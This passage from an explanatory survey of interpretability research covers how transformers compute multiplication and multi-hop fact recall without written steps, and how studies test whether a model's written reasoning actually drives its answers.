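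3. At the position of the first answer digit, two heads pick up 3 and 8, and 4 and 7. These are the products of the tens column, which determine most of the carry.
4. In the second layer, when the hundreds digit is due, attention goes to those positions and collects what the first layer left there.

Bai and colleagues compare the first layer's role to caching. They found similar routes for every answer digit. Their evidence is mainly attention patterns averaged over 1,000 problems, which is weaker than evidence from an experiment that interrupts those routes.

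An attention head only takes a weighted average, so it can't multiply 3 by 7. If it gives a share α of its attention to the 3 and the rest to the 7, its output is α times a vector for 3 plus (1 − α) times a vector for 7. The outputs for all hundred pairs of digits form ten clusters of ten points, and each cluster has the same shape as the arrangement of the ten clusters. Mathematicians call such a set of sums a Minkowski sum. Every pair has its own point, which gives later parts of the network enough information to find the product.

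The network represents a single digit n by waves that repeat every ten, five or two digits:

cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10), cos(2πn/5), sin(2πn/5) and (−1)<sup>n</sup>.

These are Fourier components. The last one separates even digits from odd ones. The pair that repeats every five digits arranges each group in a pentagon, and the two pentagons are parallel. Facing corners hold digits that differ by five, such as 2 and 7, so the ten digits form a pentagonal prism. This code suits column totals because 66 and 6 fall at the same point on a wave that repeats every ten, and only the last digit of the total goes into the answer.

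These five waves, plus a constant, account for 99% of the variation across digits in the typical final-layer vector. They would account for just over half of the variation in ten random numbers, so the fit is much better than chance. The failed network's final layer showed no obvious pattern.

### Adding the running sum to training

If the middle digits fail because the network never learns to accumulate column totals, then training it to predict those totals should help. Bai and colleagues attached a small linear readout to two attention heads in the second layer and penalised it for missing the true total t<sub>k</sub>, which they call the running sum:

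training loss = error on the answer digits + λ × average squared error on the totals,

where λ sets how much the second part counts. The two-layer network then reached 99% without ever seeing written steps. It learned the outer digits first and worked inwards, and it developed similar attention routes, along with one head that looked at all the relevant digits at once.

Suitable weights therefore exist for a network of this size, but ordinary training didn't find them. Their existence agrees with the theoretical result that fixed-depth circuits can multiply. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy works only if someone already knows the algorithm and supplies its intermediate values.

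Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to long-range dependencies, the need to combine digits that are far apart. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that these dependencies come from writing the numbers in a line and processing them with a fixed number of layers, not from multiplication itself. As evidence, Wei arranged the products of the individual binary digits in a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to update each cell repeatedly from its neighbours. After training on numbers of up to six bits, the network correctly multiplied every tested pair, up to 4,096 bits.

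This shows that the rules of multiplication are simple, but the grid setup has two advantages over answering directly. It supplies all the single-digit products in advance, and it allows more updates for longer numbers, much as written reasoning allows more steps. Transformers given the same grid learned to perform a single update perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it. A language model that receives the digits in a line and must answer at once still has to handle the long-range dependencies.

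### Spaces between the digits

A much smaller change in layout can also rescue ordinary training. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer networks on a million four-digit problems, with answers only and the highest digit first. In one format the digits stood next to each other, and in the other a space separated them, as in

1 2 3 4 * 5 6 7 8 = 0 7 0 0 6 6 5 2,

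where the extra 0 pads the answer to eight digits.

The network reached 1% without spaces and 89% with them. Two more runs with spaces, from different random starting weights, reached 80% and 78%. The format without spaces had only one run, so its figure is less certain, but the gap between the formats is far wider than the spread among the three runs with spaces. The networks with spaces again learned the outer digits first and the middle two last.

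Ordinary training succeeded with the spaces, even with the digits in the harder order. This complicates Bai and colleagues' explanation, because spaces carry no information about column totals. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the spaces help by giving the network a free position from which to predict each digit. Without them, the network has to represent the previous digit and work out the next one at the same position. But spaces also give the network more positions for computation, as filler tokens do, and they may make the columns easier to line up. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

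Satariyan and colleagues then looked at the residual stream at the space before each answer digit. In the middle layers, the vectors for different problems lay roughly on a ring, ordered by the carry into that digit's column, from 0 up to 30. The network thus represented the carry as an angle. After the last layer, the vectors were grouped by answer digit instead, as one would expect once the network has used the carry.

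To test whether the network uses this angle, they patched the vector at the space, copying it from one problem into another with the same or nearly the same column sum but a different carry. Suppose both sums are 60 and the carries are 10 and 5. The totals are then 70 and 65, so the answer digits are 0 and 5. If the vector determines the carry, copying it from the second problem into the first should change the first problem's digit from 0 to 5.

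For column 3, the thousands, patching worked in 46% of cases after the third of the six layers, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. Patching any other position at those layers had almost no effect. For columns 4 and 5, the network first computed the carry at a neighbouring space and moved it later, so patching the column's own space was less effective. Patching after the last layer is uninformative because the prediction is computed directly from the patched vector.

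Without the pairing, patching succeeded only about 10% of the time. But Satariyan and colleagues point out that with the pairing, when the column sums are equal, the digit would change in the same way whether the patched vector contained the carry or the finished total. Unequal sums would distinguish the two. If the first problem's sum were 62, copying a carry of 5 would give 67 and the digit 7, while copying the total of 65 would give the digit 5. Patching also doesn't show how the network calculates the carry.

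Nearly all the remaining mistakes were off by one. A carry that is one too high or too low would cause this. So would a small error in the position of the answer digit, because these networks also arrange the digits in a circle. A version that wrote out its steps reached 100% accuracy after 13,000 training steps, against 100,000 for the direct version. Satariyan and colleagues didn't analyse it because its computation was already in the text.

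### Rules of thumb in large pretrained models

Networks that learned arithmetic from ordinary text look quite different inside. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four pretrained models, including the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Their prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", covered all four basic operations, and each number and answer was a single token.

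In the 8-billion-parameter model, a few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operator to the final position. From about the middle layer onwards, MLPs there build up the answer. Each MLP is made up of neurons, units that become active for certain inputs and then raise or lower the scores of certain tokens. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of the MLPs' computation of the answer.

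Most of these neurons follow simple rules of thumb. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even or falls within a certain range. No single rule gives the answer to 226 − 68, but 158 satisfies many of them and so gets the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Their automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one recognisable rule.

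The researchers tested the idea by switching neurons off. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy fell less on other problems. The model still got many answers right because other rules also supported them. When the researchers instead chose the neurons that matched a particular problem, switching off 25 per layer in another model, Pythia-6.9B, brought accuracy close to zero.

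Problems that the model got wrong matched more of these neurons than problems it got right, so the errors didn't come from a shortage of rules. But in total, the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support on the problems it got wrong. This comparison used only 50 problems of each kind.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Every number in Nikankin and colleagues' problems is a single token, so the model never has to write a product digit by digit or pass a carry between columns. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has single tokens only for numbers up to 1,000, so its problems include products such as 23 × 41 = 943, but not 1234 × 5678. Nikankin and colleagues say that models which read digits separately might work differently. Satariyan and colleagues point out that large models' training data never required them to learn a systematic carry.

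### From small networks to large ones

Nikankin and colleagues doubt that mechanisms found in small specialised networks extend to general-purpose models. Even if they don't, a two-layer network that multiplies four-digit numbers perfectly shows that direct multiplication at that length doesn't require great depth, and the failures of ordinary training show that a network can fail to learn a solution it could represent. But neither result shows that Claude or Qwen stores digit pairs at earlier positions or represents carries on a ring.

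*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five open pretrained models, with roughly one to three billion parameters, on 16,991 multiplication problems of up to three digits by four digits. The prompt was just the problem and an equals sign, and the models could write at most ten tokens. Accuracy fell quickly as the numbers got longer. Gemma 4 E2B, for instance, was right on 40% of products of two two-digit numbers and 2.6% of products of two three-digit numbers.

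When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly even or odd 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% for a wrong digit chosen at random. In 37 × 48 = 1,776, for example, such an error would replace the tens digit, 7, with another odd digit, such as 5 or 9. In the two highest columns, by contrast, 64% and 85% of the errors were off by one.

Both patterns resemble those in the small networks. Bai and colleagues' digit code has a component for whether a digit is even or odd, which could stay correct when the others are wrong. A slightly wrong carry would produce errors of one in the high columns. But the first pattern was much weaker in Qwen3.5-0.8B, at 69.5%, and absent from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B. Tokenization doesn't explain the difference, because Gemma's tokenizer also splits numbers into single digits, and separating Llama's digits with spaces didn't produce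 the effect. Bolton and colleagues note that Llama and Gemma may have been too inaccurate for a pattern to show.

*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) also finds that as Qwen2.5 models get larger, more of their wrong products are off by a multiple of ten, up to 100, and carries cause them more trouble. The paper treats this as indirect evidence that the models do something like long multiplication. However, rules of thumb could produce the same errors if one set of rules got the last digit right and another put the answer in slightly the wrong range.

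We can't tell from errors alone which mechanism a model uses. Bolton and colleagues propose probing and patching as the next step. Open models that already answer four-digit products well, such as Qwen3.5-397B, would be good candidates. If patching a carry at one position reliably changed the next digit, as it did in Satariyan and colleagues' networks, the resemblance would extend to the mechanism as well as the errors.

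## Recalling one fact through another

To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model has to recall two facts from its weights, who performed the song and whom he married. A multiplication problem, by contrast, includes the information needed to solve it. Models often answer each part correctly when asked separately but get the combined question wrong unless they write out the bridge entity, John Lennon.

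### Two lookups in the right order

Suppose an 80-layer model stores the performer of "Imagine" around layer 20 and Lennon's spouse around layer 40. When the model answers directly, it can do both lookups in one forward pass. Layer 20 adds a representation of Lennon to the residual stream, attention carries it to the end of the prompt, and layer 40 uses it to retrieve Yoko Ono.

Now suppose the model stores Lennon's spouse in layer 20 and the performer of "Imagine" in layer 40. It identifies Lennon only after it has passed the layer that could have supplied his spouse, and a single forward pass can't return to an earlier layer. The model still answers "Who performed 'Imagine'?" and "Who is John Lennon's spouse?", because each question needs only one of the two layers. It fails only when it has to find the performer first and then use that result to look up the spouse.

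Writing the bridge entity removes this constraint. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name enters the first layer and passes through all 80, so it reaches the spouse fact whichever layers store it. It also matters that the name enters as ordinary tokens, the form in which it appeared throughout training.

These questions are hard for a trained model because of where it stores its facts and the form in which it can use them. The theoretical bounds on composing functions don't apply here.

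### Knowing both facts and missing the answer

In 2022 Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic knowledge. They named the failure the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the proportion of examples for which a model gets

x → f(x) and f(x) → g(f(x)) right, but x → g(f(x)) wrong.

In the "Imagine" question, x is the song, f gives a song's performer and g gives a person's spouse. The paper confirms the gap in newer models on a wider range of tasks, including translating a word's antonym into Spanish and giving the birth year of a book's author.

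A correct answer can also be misleading, because the model may not have combined any facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984, but a model that has often seen Johansson's name near "United States" can answer correctly without recalling any year, as can one that guesses a frequent host.

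Yang and colleagues therefore built a set of questions, SOCRATES, from which they removed every case where the first entity and the answer might have appeared together in training, as well as cases that a model might guess. On the remaining questions, the best models combined the two facts in 80% of cases when the bridge entity was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year.

A shortage of layers can't by itself explain the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of question, since both take two lookups in the same models. Yang and colleagues also found that the models formed an internal representation of the bridge entity more often for the kinds of question they answered well. So when the bridge entity is a year, part of the problem seems to start with the first lookup.

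### Finding the bridge entity inside the model

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) measured where in the network the two lookups happen. They generated 82,020 two-hop questions from the open database Wikidata and tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on them. To remove shortcuts, they dropped any question that a model could answer with part of it missing, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" shortened to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

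To read the bridge entity, they used Patchscopes, a method related to activation patching. It takes the vector at the last token of "Imagine" from some layer and inserts it into a different prompt, which describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with a placeholder. If the vector encodes John Lennon, the model should continue by naming and describing him. In early layers, Patchscopes finds entities that are missed by projecting the vector onto the vocabulary, as the logit lens does.

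The table gives the average layer at which the bridge entity first became readable at the end of "Imagine", and the average layer at which the correct final answer first became readable at the end of the prompt:

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity, question answered correctly | Bridge entity, answered wrongly | Final answer, answered correctly | Final answer, answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
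| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

In all six models, the bridge entity appeared in lower layers than the answer. When Biran and colleagues blocked attention from "Imagine" to the end of the prompt, seven layers at a time, the answer often changed, so information flowed along this route.

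One proposed explanation is that the model often finds the bridge entity too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact it needs next. The results only partly support this. On average, the bridge entity appeared clearly later before wrong answers than before correct ones in Llama 3 and Pythia 12B, but hardly later in Llama 2 7B, and slightly earlier in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

A second experiment tests the idea more directly. Back-patching copies a vector from a later layer to the same position in an earlier layer and continues the pass from there. If the bridge entity appeared at layer 25, for instance, back-patching could put it into layer 8, so that the layers from 8 upwards could use it. This produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions the model had answered wrongly, depending on the model and the position.

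Biran and colleagues used a generous criterion for those figures, counting a question as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, so some of the successes may be luck. Nobody using the model would know in advance which pair to choose, and Biran and colleagues don't offer back-patching as a practical method. But the results do show that in many of the failures, the model already had what it needed and would have answered correctly with another run through some of its layers.

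In the Llama models, back-patching worked somewhat better at the end of the prompt than at "Imagine". These models may therefore fail more often when looking up the spouse than when looking up the performer.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces a successful case, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers drew an attribution graph, a map of which internal features influenced which others on that prompt. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the answer became "Sacramento".

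That is good causal evidence that the model does two lookups in one pass. But the graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut as well as the two lookups. A correct answer to a familiar question may come partly from each.

### Teaching a model facts that nobody has written about

With real facts, it is very hard to be sure that the answer wasn't somewhere in the training data. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, got round this by inventing the facts. They made up 693 triplets of two people and a city, such as

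Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing.

They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on these facts, with 30 paraphrases of every question. For 450 triplets, the training also included the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with written steps and directly, to teach the models how to combine such facts. For the other 243 triplets, the models were trained only on the single facts and then tested on whether they could combine them.

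The four models had learned that Russ was married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. They could combine such facts when they wrote out the steps, but stayed at chance when they answered directly. In the two open models, the right answer scored nearly the same as an answer taken at random from another test question, and this remained so throughout training.

Could the facts simply have ended up in the wrong order? Balesni and colleagues answer with a short calculation. If each fact lands in a random layer, the marriage is as likely to be below the birthplace as above it, so about half of the questions should work:

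P(marriage below birthplace) ≈ 1/2.

Storing facts more than once would only raise the expected accuracy. If the model holds two copies of each fact, the order prevents an answer only when both copies of the birthplace lie below both copies of the marriage. That is one of six equally likely orders, so about 83% of the questions should work. If placement is random, bad ordering alone can't explain an accuracy near zero.

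The 50% figure would be too optimistic if training put every fact of this sort into the same few layers, because the model would then often recall the marriage too late to look up the birthplace. Balesni and colleagues also ran a more telling test, in which they forced the order. They trained Llama 3 8B on the marriages while changing only layers 0 to 12, then on the birthplaces while changing only layers 12 to 24, and then on two-hop questions with all layers free. The model's direct answers were barely better than chance. Training in stages also weakened its recall of the single facts and its answers with written steps, which confounds the test somewhat, but accuracy on both stayed above zero.

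The next experiment added a term to the training objective to make the model find the bridge entity, Hay. The term rewarded layer 10 for representing Hay at the point where the question finishes describing Russ's spouse. The model learned to do this for the triplets it trained on but not for the others.

Two changes to the facts did help. In one, the marriage and the birthplace of each triplet appeared in the same training document, and Llama 3 8B rose above chance on direct answers. This is weaker evidence that the model performs two lookups than it appears, because from a document that mentions Russ and then Showing, the model may learn to predict Showing from Russ without going through Hay.

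The other change is more convincing. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B facts that connect fictional people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. The model had already learned from ordinary training that Martin Odersky created Scala. When asked directly who created her favourite language, it could not have relied on a memorised pairing, because no text outside the experiment links the two people. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of these two-hop questions correctly. It could recall the real-world fact only about 65% of the time, so it combined the two facts in roughly a third of the cases where it could have.

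A language model of that size can therefore do two lookups in one pass. The reason it fails when both facts are invented is less clear. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the bridge entity has to serve as both an output and an input. When the model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. When it learns where Hay was born, it receives "Hay" as an input. In a direct answer, the internal vector that helps produce the name must also start the second lookup, and nothing in training required that. If the model writes the name first, it can then read the name as the input to the second lookup.

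On this view, Scala might work because the model had been trained on many examples of it in both roles before the experiment. Balesni and colleagues don't claim to have explained the contrast, but they take it as a reason to choose tasks carefully.

### Upper layers that learn only to name the answer

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a mechanism that would produce this kind of mismatch. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented symbols, with 2,000 entities and 40,000 single facts. The training data also contained 273,600 two-hop examples built from 95% of the facts. The remaining 5% appeared only as single facts.

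After long training, the model could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had also appeared in two-hop training examples. If that fact had appeared in training only by itself, accuracy stayed near chance. Whether the first fact had appeared in two-hop examples made little difference.

The prompt "John Lennon's spouse is" contains Lennon's name, so the lower layers can retrieve Yoko Ono right away, and the upper layers only have to turn the vector for Ono into the word. In the two-hop question, the lower layers must first find Lennon, and in Zhang and colleagues' network this bridge entity was ready only around layer 5. The upper layers must then retrieve the spouse themselves, which they can't do if they were only ever trained to turn an already retrieved answer into a word.

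They tested this by predicting the final layer's vector from the layer-5 vector with a linear formula. This worked almost perfectly for single facts, as it should if the upper layers only convert a finished answer. The fit was much worse for two-hop questions, so the upper layers were doing more than that conversion. They also gave the upper layers extra training on the neglected 5% of facts, supplying the entities and relations as internal vectors instead of tokens. Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially without any further two-hop examples.

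A looped network offers a neater repair. Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so the vectors in effect went through the same four layers twice. The layers that find Lennon on the first pass are then also the ones that look up the spouse on the second, and they have learned that fact already. Accuracy on the questions that had defeated the ordinary network became:

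| Looped network | Only the later fact unpractised | Both facts unpractised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, invented symbols | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, invented symbols | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, facts from Wikidata in ordinary language | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, facts from Wikidata in ordinary language | 74% | 62% |

Sharing the weights also made the network's vector for the bridge entity at layer 5 resemble the vector that the same entity has at layer 1 when it appears in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. It was about 0 in the ordinary network and 0.81 in the looped one.

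Looping doesn't guarantee this. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), a looped transformer never answered more than 1.2% of the questions about bridge entities that it hadn't practised with. The amount of practice probably explains the difference. Zhang and Chen's training data had two two-hop sentences for each single fact those sentences drew on, and doubling that ratio didn't help. Zhang and colleagues used a ratio of 7.2, and other successful looped models also had at least 6.8.

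Zhang and Chen then built Baton, a looped design that does something close to writing down the bridge entity. Between the two loops, it passes on the network's prediction of the bridge entity as a token embedding, the vector a token has when it first enters the network. When training scored only the final answer, two of the three versions of Baton answered nearly all the questions.

Another version of the experiment passed on the internal vector itself. Accuracy dropped to 3% or less, even though that vector predicted the right bridge entity for at least 99.9% of the questions. The network had found Lennon and had a second full run through its layers to use the name, but it failed because the name came in the wrong form. This is the most direct evidence so far that writing an intermediate answer helps by more than adding depth.

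Language models, however, learn to predict every token, not only final answers. When Zhang and Chen trained the better-behaved version of Baton that way, its accuracy rose to an average peak of 78%, then fell to 49% by the end of training. During the decline it could still recall both facts and still found the bridge entity nearly every time. Giving it the correct bridge entity recovered at most 18 percentage points, so the loss was mainly in the later lookup. Zhang and Chen could not explain the decline. Their networks have only a few million parameters and were trained on sentences of one fixed form, so the same decline may or may not occur in large language models.

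### When the facts are in the prompt

All of these explanations involve facts stored in the weights. If storage were the whole problem, models should do well when the prompt states both facts. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this on models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on one or two trillion tokens of web text. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, then says of three others that each was born in the same year as one of the first three. For example:

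- Ann was born in 1987.
- Bob was born in the same year as Ann.

The model has to complete "Bob was born in the year of". Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%.

When the prompt stated a person's birth year, with no unrelated text in between, every model gave it correctly at least 99% of the time. When the models had to reach the year through another fact, nearly all of them scored within five percentage points of guessing. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, but they lost most of that advantage when Allen-Zhu mixed in 500 tokens of unrelated text. The ability was only starting to appear in the largest models. Allen-Zhu suggests adding simple reasoning examples to the training data early, so that models don't have to learn the skill later.

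These were base models, with no training after pretraining. Llama 3 8B, which was trained on far more text and then tuned to follow instructions, scored above zero when Balesni and colleagues put the facts for a two-hop question in its prompt among ten unrelated triplets. So 8 billion parameters is not a threshold in itself.

The task is easy for a much larger model. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 complete lookup tables in the prompt, such as a list of every relevant year and its Nobel laureate, and asked it to follow a chain through them. With the problem and tables repeated, Opus 4.5 followed two or three steps perfectly and four steps more than 75% of the time, with no written reasoning. However, the model only had to match text, without remembering anything.

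### How far recent models get

Greenblatt also tested chains of facts that the prompt doesn't supply. The questions join well-known facts in combinations that people are unlikely to have written about, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. In a three-hop example, the model must name the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state is Nebraska, and its flower is goldenrod. Always giving the most common answer would score under 5%.

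Models had to answer at once. In one condition, filler counting from 1 to 300 followed the question:

| Model | Two-hop, no filler | Two-hop, filler | Three-hop, no filler | Three-hop, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, released in 2023, correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions. Missing knowledge doesn't explain the errors, at least in Claude. Opus 4.5 correctly answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions, and 96.8% of the multi-hop questions when it could reason in writing, but its direct answers were less accurate than those of the older Opus 4.

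Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Accuracy fell more steeply than it would if each extra hop only added another opportunity for error. Gemini 3 Pro kept a little over half of its accuracy from two hops to three, and losing the same proportion again would leave it with about 19% at four. Four lookups in a row don't seem to fit in a single forward pass, though the comparison is rough because the longer chains also use different facts.

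The Gemini 3 Pro figures may be inflated because the model's reasoning can't be switched off. To prevent reasoning, Greenblatt gave it 20 examples with bare answers, counted any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong, and limited replies to 20 tokens. The model could in principle still have reasoned without the provider reporting it, and Greenblatt put the chance that this seriously inflated the results at a little under 10%. Its four-hop accuracy is evidence against hidden reasoning, because it was not much better than chance and a model that was reasoning should have done much better.

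Another of Greenblatt's comparisons separates the number of facts a question requires from the number of steps. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that future models would still struggle to combine facts without written steps, and posed two questions to test this. The easier one is to add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death. A model can recall the two numbers, 92 and 76, in parallel and then add them. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered correctly in all 128 attempts.

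The harder question is which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The sum is 82, so the element is lead. The model can't look up the element until it has the sum. Opus 4.5 failed in all 128 attempts. Gemini 3 Pro was right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without.

The pattern held over many questions of both kinds. Opus 4.5 answered 85.7% of the sums correctly, but only 7.3% of the questions that also required turning the sum into an element. Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0% and 36.0%. Most of the difficulty came from the one additional lookup, which could only be done after the others.

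OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since done much better than its GPT-5.6 Sol at multi-hop questions without written steps, with the API reporting zero reasoning tokens. On a selection of questions that Sol answers badly, Astra does well on some, moderately on others and badly on the rest. This selection illustrates the improvement but doesn't measure its size. Astra reportedly uses looped layers, which would fit Zhang and colleagues' account, but better training or a larger model could also explain the gain.

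### What the model computes over filler

The improvements from filler are large for text with no content. Greenblatt's results don't show whether the model computes anything at the filler positions or whether the filler is just a cue to be careful. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) investigated this question by examining the internals of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.

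One of their tasks uses two-hop questions about spelling, such as which letter comes last in the name of the capital of Haryana, a state in India. The bridge entity is Chandigarh. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these questions from 61% to 70% and Kimi K2's from 69% to 75%. Dots, numbers and the alphabet had similar effects across the tasks, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as one would expect if the model uses the filler positions to work on a question it has already read.

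The logit lens showed intermediate results at the filler positions. On questions that add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, one number appeared early in the filler and the other later, and their sum appeared just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, usually both numbers still appeared but the sum was missing, which means the model had recalled the facts and failed to add them.

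Brauer and colleagues then tested whether the model used what it had computed at the filler positions. They took pairs of questions that differed in one fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93 and another person's age at death plus 93. They copied only the stored vectors at the filler positions from one question into the other. With 100 dots as filler, the answer to the question they had copied from typically rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. If the dots had only cued the model to be careful, the cue would have been the same for both questions, and copying it couldn't have had this effect. They ran this test on arithmetic but not on the questions about capitals, where the evidence is less direct.

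Filler adds positions but hardly any depth, so it is not obvious why it helps with a chain of lookups. In a third task from Brauer and colleagues, solving a small system of equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order across layers as they did without filler, but were spread over more positions. The model seems to run its usual computation at more positions rather than run a longer one. That could make each lookup more reliable without allowing an additional one, which would explain why Greenblatt's four-hop questions stayed near chance even with filler.

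## Finding the computation in written reasoning

A model that writes "John Lennon performed Imagine" before it answers "Yoko Ono" appears to have used the written name to find the spouse. The text alone doesn't prove this. Writing the sentence might have helped only by giving the model more positions to compute at, or the model might have settled on Yoko Ono while reading the question and then written a sentence that leads there. Researchers can test these possibilities by changing the text or by examining the network while it writes.

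### Three things the text could be doing

A model solves the problem "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?" by writing B = 5 and then A = 6.

The text may store a result. One forward pass computes that B is 5 and writes it down, and a later pass reads the 5 and adds 1. A computation can move into text in this sense, but the additions still happen inside forward passes.

The text may instead help only by adding positions where the model can compute. The written 5 would then be irrelevant, and a row of dots would help just as much. The filler results are evidence against this, since filler helped Claude Opus 4.5 far less than written reasoning did and could not replace the running results in He and colleagues' permutation task.

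Finally, the model may have determined the answer before it wrote anything. The 6 would then be present in its activations at the end of the question, and the written steps would only explain it. Editing or deleting the steps would not change the answer.

One solution can mix all three. For example, a model may have the result of an easy step before writing it but need the text to work out a harder one. Tests of individual steps are therefore the most informative.

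### Changing a written number

The simplest test is to change a number in the working and see whether the model uses the new one. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on sums of two three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the model's usual working is

111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546. So the sum is 546.

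They changed the second sum to begin "611 + 30 =" and let the model complete it. The model should write 641 if it reads the written number, but still write 541 if it gets the total from somewhere else. Across 256 problems and five places in the working, it followed the altered number 39.3% of the time on average. Even at the place where it only had to copy the finished total into "So the sum is", it copied an altered total only about half the time.

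Kang and colleagues conclude that in the other half of those cases, the model had determined its answer independently of the written steps. The test doesn't quite show that, because a model that ignores an altered total could have recomputed it from "541 + 5" just before it in the text or from "111 + 435" in the question. When the same result is available elsewhere, changing one token shows only whether the model depends on that token, not whether it ignores the text. *Breaking the Chain* (2026), which edits intermediate results in tasks such as checking claims against tables, also found that the effect of an edit depends on whether the answer can be worked out from the original input.

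In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues let the model continue freely after the altered step and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand. In 73%, the model explicitly corrected the error, with remarks such as "Wait, 112 + 100 = 212". In 3%, it carried the error through to a wrong answer, and in 13% it reasoned with the wrong number but still gave the right answer. In the remaining 10%, it offset the error in a later step. For example, when the working for 252 + 175 had been altered to start with 252 + 500, the model continued with "− 325", which gave the correct 427. That subtraction is hard to explain unless the model already had the answer or could quickly compute it. But three-digit addition is easy enough that a model may well be able to do it without writing anything.

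Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a similar test on questions of varying difficulty. They took solutions in which Gemma-2-9B had reasoned its way to a correct answer, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The table shows how often the error carried through to a wrong final answer:

| Questions | Usual accuracy | Error carried through |
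|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

These rows are not strictly comparable, because Jia and Mu changed numbers in the GSM8K solutions but inserted false statements in the others, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. In a fairer comparison, with altered numbers throughout, errors carried through in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on the multi-step arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. The model's answers depended more on the written reasoning when the task was harder for it.

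Jia and Mu describe the low figure for GSM8K as evidence that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks. The figure fits a weaker reading just as well. Because the model went on writing after the altered step, it may have redone only that step and relied on everything it wrote afterwards. It was also hard to distinguish silently ignoring an error from correcting it. Among the runs that didn't end in a wrong answer, an AI judge labelled from 4% to 89% as silent, depending on its instructions. The label for whether the error carried through was much more reliable, and two human annotators agreed on it in all 500 cases they checked.

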